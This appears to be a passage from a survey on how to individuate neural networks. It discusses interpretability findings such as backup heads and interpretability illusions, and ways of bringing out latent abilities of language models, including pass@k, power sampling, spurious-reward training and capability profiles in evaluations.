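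The main experiment used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", which requires identifying Simba before Scar. Each model answered 10 or 11 of them well enough to include. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential units and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). In 28 of the 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the correct one. Replacing the activations of 12 random units never had this effect.

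Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. The smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight units, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no unit in common could each change it. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence was lower, as measured by the gap between its scores for the right answer and the intermediate one. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the gap was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing the results for one model, and therefore calls the finding exploratory.

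The link with confidence may be little more than arithmetic. The units' effects were mostly additive, so when the gap is small, a few units are enough to close it, and a different few often can too. The alternatives are also ways of changing an answer, not necessarily ways the model normally arrives at one.

In another of Yavuz's experiments, on a smaller Qwen model, setting 12 units to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. But giving the units the values they had for other countries changed almost nothing, because their activations hardly varied from question to question. The model needed the units to answer, yet there was no sign that they carried information about the country.

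### Comparing families of implementations

A long list of explanations is compatible with both sides of the philosophical dispute. Defenders of a total view can accept every genuine explanation as a fact about the network, while defenders of the task-relative view can say that the task leaves the choice open. Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. They point out that classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

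It is hard to tell whether two networks work in the same way when each has several explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes comparing families of explanations rather than single ones. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two models share an interpretation without specifying it.

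The test uses variants of each model, made by altering parts outside its circuit for the task. It measures whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where "closer" means that a linear map can translate one set into the other with less error. If the two models work the same way, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

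Sun and Toneva tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew, which decide whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On the task with names, the averages were 0.73 or more within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

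This comparison lets Sun and Toneva distinguish the 600 networks, even though all of them solve the same task with at least 96% accuracy, while still ignoring structure that the task doesn't use. The task-relative view previously lacked a way to do this. A weakness is that one must know which parts of a model are outside its circuit before making the variants. If Chen and colleagues are right, a task can have many circuits, and a part outside one may belong to another. The family of variants, and perhaps the score, could then depend on the circuit one starts with.

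### Backup components

Some structures do very little until another part of the network fails. Researchers made the main discoveries about them between 2022 and 2024, starting with work on GPT-2 and the task with names. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, copy the right name into the answer. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found other heads that are mostly inactive but start copying the name when an experimenter removes the usual ones.

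In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw something similar on a larger scale. When they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it would be expected to encourage backups.

Some of this compensation comes from parts that were already active. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in the task with names to two such heads, and describes their normal effect as lowering the score of a name that other heads are copying. When an experimenter removes the copying heads, these two lower the score less, which offsets part of the loss.

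Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how several families of models compensate for a removed head on ordinary text. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has then made up 0.3. They found that such repair is common but usually incomplete, and that it varies greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeds the original loss. Possibly 30% of it comes from a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Removing one contribution makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left, and it would be odd to call that a backup algorithm.

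Genuine backup heads affect what a network would do if other parts failed, so a total view includes them in the network's computational identity. On the task-relative view, they count only if the task includes continuing to work after damage.

Chen and colleagues say that their rival circuits, unlike backups, are already active when the model runs normally. Their main test can't establish this, because it runs each circuit by itself, with about 96% of the model's connections set to zero. That is far more damage than removing a few heads. A circuit that works under those conditions is sufficient for the task, but it might contribute little when the rest of the model is intact.

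### Pathways that an intervention may open

An intervention can also give a structure an effect that it never has in ordinary use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that outputs its input. For an input x, its three hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ passes the input to the output. h₁ is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it, and h₂ is dormant, because changing it would affect the output but it never changes.

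| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| input 1, with h₃ copied from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| input 1, with h₁ + h₂ copied from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, an experimenter rotates the coordinates, replaces the sum of h₁ and h₂, and keeps their difference fixed. This increases h₂ to 2, a value it never has otherwise, and the output changes as it would if the experimenter had replaced the real signal. Anyone who saw only the output would conclude that h₁ + h₂ stores the input.

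Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. They used learned rotations to train a direction in one layer to carry information about the order of the names. Replacing the activations along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but replacing the whole layer, which includes the direction, increased the preference by 8%. They called the apparent discovery an interpretability illusion.

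Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label "illusion". One of Makelov and colleagues' tests removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output and checks whether the effect remains. Wu and colleagues applied this test to h₃, the unit that carries the signal, and the output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test would also reject the correct unit. They also pointed out that the GPT-2 experiment changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they took as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended using scores by arguing that several components often share a job, so one of them may shift the score without changing the answer.

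The two groups disagree less about the three-unit network. Wu and colleagues describe it as copying its input in two ways at once, like the formula x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that one can rotate the hidden layer so that the "illusory" direction and h₃ swap roles. They object to doing this in a real model because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. So the dispute depends partly on whether a network's division into components limits how one may group its states, much as Chalmers's requirement of separate regions did for physical systems.

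Later work measures the problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* adds that an intervention can seem harmless in one context and change the network's behaviour in another, so researchers should test it in several. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of each learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no training and so shows what the network produces by itself. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of separate directions add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions push the output the opposite way. In the experiment on GPT-2, the rest of the layer would have pushed it back by roughly 55 percentage points.

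Most of the excess came from the usual way of training the directions, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained them to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of it disappeared. This is good evidence that a large learned effect often reflects the training method more than the network. But comparing the sizes of the two effects doesn't expose every dormant pathway. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison would miss it.

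Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether such pathways are illusions or, as Wu and colleagues suggest, real hidden structure. They propose testing whether inputs can open the pathways or whether this requires editing the activations. In the three-unit network, no input can open the pathway, because h₂ is 0 for every x. In a language model, some unusual prompt might. The pathway would then affect the unedited model's behavior, and it would be relevant even on the task-relative view if the task included such prompts.

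## Experiments that bring out untested abilities of AI models

Most people who test a language model judge its abilities by how many problems it solves, without examining its circuits. This can mislead them, because a different prompt might have brought out an ability that seemed to be missing, or the model might have memorised the answers it got right. We need to know what it is for a model to have an ability before we can decide whether untested abilities belong to its computational identity.

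### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it tried. The idea comes from a long philosophical tradition about human abilities.

The running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so he has to be reliable. A mistake in a badly lit room doesn't show that he lacks the ability, because competence can fail to show up in performance. And a perfect score proves little if he has already seen these vases with their labels, or if he is only picking out the most worn vases, which happen to be the forgeries.

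Reliability and the gap between competence and performance suggest that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use this simple definition, but it is too broad. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding the numbers.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about what the model's output is directed at. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at X. They call producing such output "trying" to do X, without assuming that the model has a will or intentions.

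To test whether a model is trying to do X, an experimenter changes the input in ways that matter to X, which should change the output, and in ways that don't, which should leave the output the same. If the input is "what is 23 + 34", the experimenter can replace 23 with 24, or replace "what is" with "what is the sum of". The model instructed to say 57 fails the first test, and a model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second.

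Taken literally, the test has a small flaw. Changing the question to 24 + 33 alters both numbers but not their sum, so a model that adds perfectly would still output 57. The experimenter should use changes that alter the right answer.

The worry about coincidence is practical. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study of the language model BERT by McCoy and colleagues. BERT scored well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

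Harding and Sharadin take the model to be its weights and architecture, and treat the prompt, the surrounding software and the procedure for choosing words from the model's probabilities as background conditions. They regard this as a useful convention, which fits the way evaluators vary these conditions while keeping the weights fixed. It implies that a fair comparison of two models should give each the conditions that suit it best. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, similarly warn evaluators against overlooking auxiliary factors that make a competent model perform badly.

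The analysis faces several objections, most of which Harding and Sharadin discuss themselves. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same outputs. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking inside the model in such cases, although the experiments on small networks showed that this can produce many explanations instead of one. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the experimenter has few irrelevant details to vary.

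A harder case is a model trained so well that no prompt could get it to attempt X. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. One solution, which Harding and Sharadin borrow from work on human abilities, is to require that some action by which the model would achieve X be practically available to it. For a language model, they measure availability by how likely the model is to produce the relevant kind of text.

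The phrase "some set of background conditions" is also very broad. The surrounding software could include a program that generates millions of texts and a checker that keeps only the correct one. Harding and Sharadin say that very complex scaffolding amounts to a new model, but there is no sharp line between conditions that reveal an ability and conditions that supply it. This problem applies to each of the experiments below.

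### Three things that people call latent

Researchers describe abilities as "latent" in at least three situations, and the total view of computational identity treats them differently.

| What is latent | How one reaches it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| unused structure | it is active already | the pair of OR-gates in Shagrir's machine while someone uses it to add |
| unexercised ability | other inputs or another way of sampling, with the same weights | arithmetic that a model gets right only when it shows its working |
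| trainable ability | a change of weights | a type of puzzle that a model never solves before training |

The total view includes unused structure by definition. The backup components and rival circuits in language models may be examples, to the extent that they operate in the intact network.

An unexercised ability involves states that the model isn't in now and may never enter. The total view covers such an ability only if it includes dispositions, meaning facts about what the model would do with other inputs. The accounts of implementation by Chalmers and by Geiger and colleagues both include dispositions, and a total view that left them out would lose the best reply to Putnam's argument about rocks.

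Abilities that a model could gain through training are different, because new weights make a new automaton. Harding and Sharadin accept this and treat a model before and after fine-tuning as two models. A defender of the total view could include the training program in the system, so that the weights become part of its changing state. But this larger system would have every ability that any amount of training could produce. Ruling most of these out requires a limit on training, and nothing in the model's structure determines what that limit should be.

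Suppose a unit outputs its weighted sum or 0, whichever is larger. If we double all the weights leading into it and halve the weights leading out, the network still gives the same output for every input. But the same training step will generally change the original and rescaled networks by different amounts, because the size of each adjustment depends on the activations and weights next to it. So what a network could learn from a given course of training depends on more than its input-output function. Harding and Sharadin describe individuation by weights and architecture as individuation by the function a model computes. This is harmless when the weights stay fixed, but not when someone is about to train the model.

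### Showing the working

The best-known way to bring out an unexercised ability is to ask a model to reason step by step. Researchers showed in 2022 that this could greatly improve performance on multi-step problems. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues titled their paper on the subject *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, where "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples.

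A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it has to answer a multiplication problem immediately, it must do all the work in the few passes through the network that produce the answer. If it writes down the partial products first, each becomes part of the input for later passes, so no single pass has to do much. A request to show the working contains no information about the particular problem.

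Harding and Sharadin distinguish step-by-step reasoning from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes some solved examples. They think that examples mainly help a model to try the right task, while step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying. But solved examples can convey a method as well as identify the task, so an evaluator who uses many of them has more reason to ask how much of the ability came from the prompt.

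### Trying the same problem many times

A base model has learned only to predict text. Companies often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to make it reason better. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of text that led to right answers more likely. Because training changes the weights, it appears to give the model new abilities.

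Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the base model could already solve the same problems if it had enough attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has the same chance p of solving a problem each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%.

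The researchers compared base and trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of mathematics with images gave similar results.

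An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises A to 90% but reduces B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, it falls from 96% to 50%, because the trained model can no longer solve B. Yue and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off during training. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 declined.

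A wrong argument can end in the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school-level problems, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The trained model had also answered 25 correctly, with at least one sound solution for 23. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

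This is good evidence that the base models could produce most of the solutions, but Harding and Sharadin require reliability, and one success in a hundred attempts is not reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability of success, on a range from near-impossible tasks to reliably solvable ones, with uncertain ones in between. By that standard, training that raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 90% has given it a capability, even if it could have produced every one of its solutions before.

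The measure also relies on an answer key. Someone with 256 different answers and no key must choose one, and identifying the right one could take up to eight yes-or-no questions. The key's contribution is small compared with solving the problem, but it grows with the number of attempts. A program that typed random letters would eventually produce every correct proof, but identifying those proofs would depend entirely on the checker. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and it makes it important that the base models succeeded within 1,024 attempts.

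### Sampling without an answer key

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get better answers from base models without training, extra data or a checker. Their method, power sampling, favours whole answers to which the model assigns a high probability. If the model gives an answer x the probability p(x), the method is designed to produce x with a probability proportional to p(x)^α. They set α to 4, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

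This differs from lowering the standard temperature setting, which makes the most likely tokens even likelier at each step separately. Suppose an answer can start in two ways. Start A leads to one complete answer with a probability of 0.4, and start B leads to two complete answers with a probability of 0.3 each.

| Method | Weight of start A | Weight of start B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
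| ordinary sampling | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.3 | 40% |
| low temperature | 0.4⁴ | (0.3 + 0.3)⁴ | 16% |
| power sampling | 0.4⁴ | 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ | 61% |

Low temperature favours B because B has more of the probability, while power sampling favours A because A leads to the single most likely answer.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate. They start with a draft, pick a random point in it and let the model rewrite everything after that point. They then keep the new version or the old one, with odds that depend on how likely the model finds each, and repeat. Their results for the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as percentages of problems solved in one attempt, were:

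| Method | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

The power sampler had to generate almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it did not have access to the correct answers. Its gains are therefore stronger evidence of an unexercised ability than gains from repeated sampling with an answer key. The low-temperature result may be the most striking, though, because lowering the temperature alone gave 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500.

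Later results are less favourable to power sampling. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared it with sampling at a fairly low temperature. Power sampling raised the MATH-500 scores of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, which left them roughly 8 to 12 points behind the trained models. On the AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, it brought no consistent gain. One base model solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems with power sampling, 10% with ordinary sampling and 16.7% when it always chose the most likely next token. Power sampling also increased the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

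Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, questioned whether the power distribution is the right target. They fine-tuned a base model to match it far more closely than the samplers do, and found gains that were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. They conclude that power sampling helps by picking out sequences to which the model already assigns high probability, which doesn't require matching the distribution. Samplers that use less compute can also pick out such sequences. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, rewrite drafts mainly at points where the model is uncertain. Their sampler reached 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was up to 12.6 times faster than the original.

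*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that one can also reach the same target by training. Suppose the reward for an answer x is log p(x), where p is the original model's probability, and a penalty of strength β discourages the new model from moving away from the original. In general, the best policy for such training gives x a probability proportional to p(x) times e^(reward/β). With this reward, that becomes

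p(x) × p(x)^(1/β) = p(x)^(1 + 1/β)

If β is 1/3, the exponent is 4, as in Karan and Du's experiments. Training of this kind changes a model's weights, but someone could in principle have got the improved behaviour from the old ones. A gain from training therefore does not by itself show that an ability was out of reach before.

### Borrowing a few words from a trained model

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of a trained model's advantage lies in a small number of choices. They tested a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

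The trained model supplied four per cent of the tokens, which came to around 250 per solution because the solutions averaged more than 6,000 tokens. Each borrowed token influenced everything the base model wrote afterwards. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful solutions to problems on which the base model had failed in all 16 of its attempts. Three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. When they used the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, accuracy was only 14.7%. The result shows that the two models differ in relatively few decisions, but not that the base model could have made those decisions alone, since a trained model made them.

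A simpler intervention is better evidence about the base model. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. The word is the same for every problem, so it cannot contain any of the solutions. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" in the base model's solutions reduced accuracy to 4.5%, so the word's position apparently matters.

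With 256 attempts, the base and trained models solved almost the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning, since no finite number of samples reveals everything a model could write.

### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

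If training improves a model without giving it information about the task, the model must have supplied most of the improvement itself. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether an answer was right. Shao and colleagues report these gains on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
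|---|---|
| the right answer | 29.1 |
| the answer the model gave most often | 27.1 |
| the right answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| chance | 21.4 |
| the right format | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about mathematics, and training on one problem can hardly teach a model the methods for 500 others. Improvement after such training therefore seems to be strong evidence that the model already had the ability, though only certain models improved in this way.

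Random rewards have a consistent effect even though they should favour good and bad answers equally. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is a 20% increase. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because probabilities can't exceed 1. The limit therefore restrains rare choices more than common ones, so training can strengthen habits the model already had. If those habits help with mathematics, the model's score goes up.

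Others suspect that the model's training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this makes such results unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a switch inside the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it identifies leaked questions as those the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what it needs to prove. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that its authors believe were new to the model. It concludes that random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens.

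Karan and Du's results fit that explanation. On the same model and benchmark, they gained 19.4 points without any training by lowering the temperature, which also reduces entropy. Training with random rewards gained 21.4. Much of what the training brought out may therefore have been available just by changing the temperature. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including this one. They point out that the papers' starting scores differ from those in official releases or standardised tests, and argue that training should at least beat a good prompt before it is credited with better reasoning.

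If these explanations are right, the model already had the ability but had not used it, and did not need training to acquire it. But if the model had memorised the answers, that would be a different ability. By Harding and Sharadin's test, a model that recalls the answers to known problems is not trying to solve them. Testing it on new problems would show whether it was recalling answers or solving the problems.

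### Training that adds something

Some experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities that repeated sampling does not reveal. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of puzzles with 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The starting model, which had 4 billion weights, did not fully solve any of them in 128 attempts, but it solved them all after training in stages.

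That is hard to explain as sharpening. If a model fails 128 times on each of 100 problems, its average chance of success is probably below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary training would also have had nothing to learn from, because it relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, and there are none when every attempt gets zero. This helps explain why the training had to proceed in stages.

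Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, similarly report that prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies that the base models could not reach even with extensive sampling. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on an ordered series of problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. Short training mostly taught a model to format its answers properly. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the grading ignored format, which suggests a modest gain in reasoning. In a separate test, a small model had got 29 school-level problems wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29, which is not very surprising because single attempts succeeded 23.5% of the time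 on average. The problems had looked impossible only because the original test recorded a single answer, made up of the model's most likely tokens.

These findings are compatible. Reinforcement learning can improve a base model's score on tasks it sometimes solves just by making success more frequent, and long or carefully staged training can apparently teach it to solve tasks it never solved before. The sceptical results come mostly from small or medium-sized models with fairly short training, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change them.

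They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, raised performance above the base model's at every number of attempts they tested. The extra ability clearly came from the stronger model, since the training texts contain its reasoning.

### A good classifier inside a random network

The most extreme claim about hidden abilities is that even an untrained network can have them. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), by Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues, describes a large image-recognition network whose weights were random and never changed. Part of it could classify photographs as well as ResNet-34, a smaller, trained network. To find this part, the researchers gave each connection a score, used labelled photographs to adjust the scores and kept the highest-scoring connections.

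The random network couldn't recognise cats and dogs before anyone searched it, because its outputs were useless and no choice of photograph would have improved them. So containing the right structure is not enough for having a capability.

The hidden classifier is also unlike the OR-gates in Shagrir's machine, which go through all their states while the machine adds. In the intact random network, signals from connections outside the classifier change the activation of each of its units. The classifier works only after someone removes those connections, which amounts to setting their weights to zero. So in the random network, image recognition is a trainable ability, even though the remaining weights keep their original values. A total view is compatible with this as long as it counts only structures that operate in the whole system, not every structure that would operate if the rest were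 missing. The same standard would exclude any of the rival circuits in GPT-2 that work only in isolation.

Choosing the connections also supplied most of the ability. There are about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 connections out of 100, and this network had millions of connections. With so many possible parts, we should expect some to do well at almost any task. Because the weights were random, the network was just as likely to contain an equally consistent classifier that called every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and only the labelled photographs provided a basis for choosing the right one. Much the same happened when researchers found algorithms in random language models by using complicated alignment maps.

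We can compare how much information an intervention supplies with how much performance it brings out. Selecting a classifier from a random network requires a decision about every connection, guided by many labelled examples. Starting a solution with "Alright" adds only one word and helps with many different problems, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights.

Harding and Sharadin make a slightly different suggestion: if fine-tuning a model to do a task takes little computing power, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They propose the computing power needed as a measure of how hard the ability is to bring out. But computing power doesn't measure how much information the training gives the model about the task. A short run on worked solutions can teach a model a method it never had. A long run with random rewards gives it no information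 about the right answers. Success after a little fine-tuning is therefore much better evidence of an existing ability when the training examples don't show how to do the task.

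## How AI models are described in evaluations, company documents and law

Evaluators, companies and legislators have to describe AI models whether or not philosophers agree on what makes a computational system the one it is. They usually start from a benchmark score, which measures how a model did on one set of questions. But a company choosing a model wants to know how it will do on the company's own tasks, and a regulator wants to know how it will do on tasks nobody has tried yet, so both need a way to draw broader conclusions about the model from its scores.

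### Abilities behind the scores

Suppose an artificial agent in a simulated arena has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. It has to understand that the hidden reward still exists, remember which wall it is behind, and find a way there. If it fails, the score doesn't show which of these went wrong. But if the same agent does well on difficult navigation tasks and on memory tasks, it probably doesn't understand that hidden things still exist.

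Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, turned this reasoning into a statistical method. They list the demands of each task, such as how far away and how small the reward is, and write formulas for how demands and abilities combine. They then work backwards from an agent's successes and failures to the abilities that best explain them. In one test they used 69 simple tasks and 68 agents from a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. Leaving out a term for noise, their formula was

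chance of success = navigation performance × visual performance

Each factor rises as the agent's ability exceeds the task's demand. The formula multiplies them because skill at moving around is useless to an agent that can't see the reward.

In a hypothetical example, one agent has factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and another has 0.5 and 0.9, so both succeed 45% of the time. If the rewards become too large for either agent to miss, the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 50%. Burden and colleagues found agents in the middle of the ranking whose two abilities differed noticeably.

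Such a profile predicts more than a score does. Burden and colleagues obtained it without knowing anything about how the agents worked, so it doesn't describe their structure. Two agents with equal navigation ability might use completely different algorithms. The researchers also decided in advance which abilities to look for.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026), a more recent paper on language models, treats a benchmark score as a noisy observation that depends on the prompt, the sampling and the scoring rule as well as on the model. It divides benchmarks into capability slices, which are groups of test questions that share four features: the information the model needs, the type of task, the operations that solve it and the required form of the answer. It defines a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour across a slice.

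In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions, fell from about 47 to 25 after further training. The model often gave the right answer and then carried on writing, because the training had left out the signal that teaches a model when to stop, though the lower score looked like a loss of reasoning ability. When the researchers restored the signal and kept the same data, the score rose to 66.

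The other case was a real weakness in mathematics. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved 6.67% of the 2025 AIME problems and none from 2026. It had particular trouble with certain combinations of operations, such as keeping track of constraints while checking boundary cases. Training aimed at the weakest combinations raised both figures to 26.67%. An engineer who saw only the benchmark scores could not have told that this model needed to learn more mathematics while the other needed to learn when to stop.

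Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, intervene on the task. Many questions about images and videos depend on preliminary ones. To put events in order, for instance, a model may first have to work out where each camera was. Hu and colleagues define three kinds of "causal capability", which they measure by changing what the prompt contains:

- *Natural capability* is the chance of success without help.
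- *Intrinsic capability* is the chance of success when the prompt includes the right answers to the preliminary questions.
- *Resilience capability* is the chance of success when the prompt includes wrong answers to them.

On tasks classed as cognitive, 12 leading models averaged 41% without help and 72% when given the right preliminary answers, so more than half of their errors had come from earlier steps. On spatial and temporal tasks, nearly three-quarters of the errors remained even with this help. A reader who saw only the unaided scores could blame reasoning for many failures that began with perception.

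"Intrinsic" is a rather strong word for this measure. The prompt already includes part of the work, so the 72% describes only the last step, not what the model can do by itself. Wrong preliminary answers also improved the cognitive scores of 10 of the 12 models, perhaps because even a wrong answer indicates which steps to consider.

All these methods need some failures, but the best models now get nearly everything right on many benchmarks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether correct answers still carry information. The researchers chose questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly. They collected only correct solutions from 16 newer models and had a language model compare the solutions in pairs. They used these comparisons to predict how well the newer models would do on harder questions. Their prediction error was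 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed every new model was as good as the average earlier one.

Models with identical scores can differ in how they reach their answers, and these differences help predict what else the models can do. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. This fits the task-relative view quite well. The models are alike if the task is only to give the right answer, but if the written solution also counts as output, we can tell them apart without examining their weights.

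The method is less reliable when new models work differently from earlier ones. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and write out long solutions before answering. In mathematics and science, the comparisons did no better than the simple assumption in four of the ten periods examined.

### One number for a whole model

Companies that want to track progress often prefer a single number to a profile. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on a method that Anthropic used to assess its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how to combine many benchmarks into one score. The method uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

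P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on easier ones. Because the formula puts models and benchmarks on one scale, evaluators can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, from the same set of notes, cautions that the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The drawback of a single scale is that a model that is strong at programming and weak at science can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

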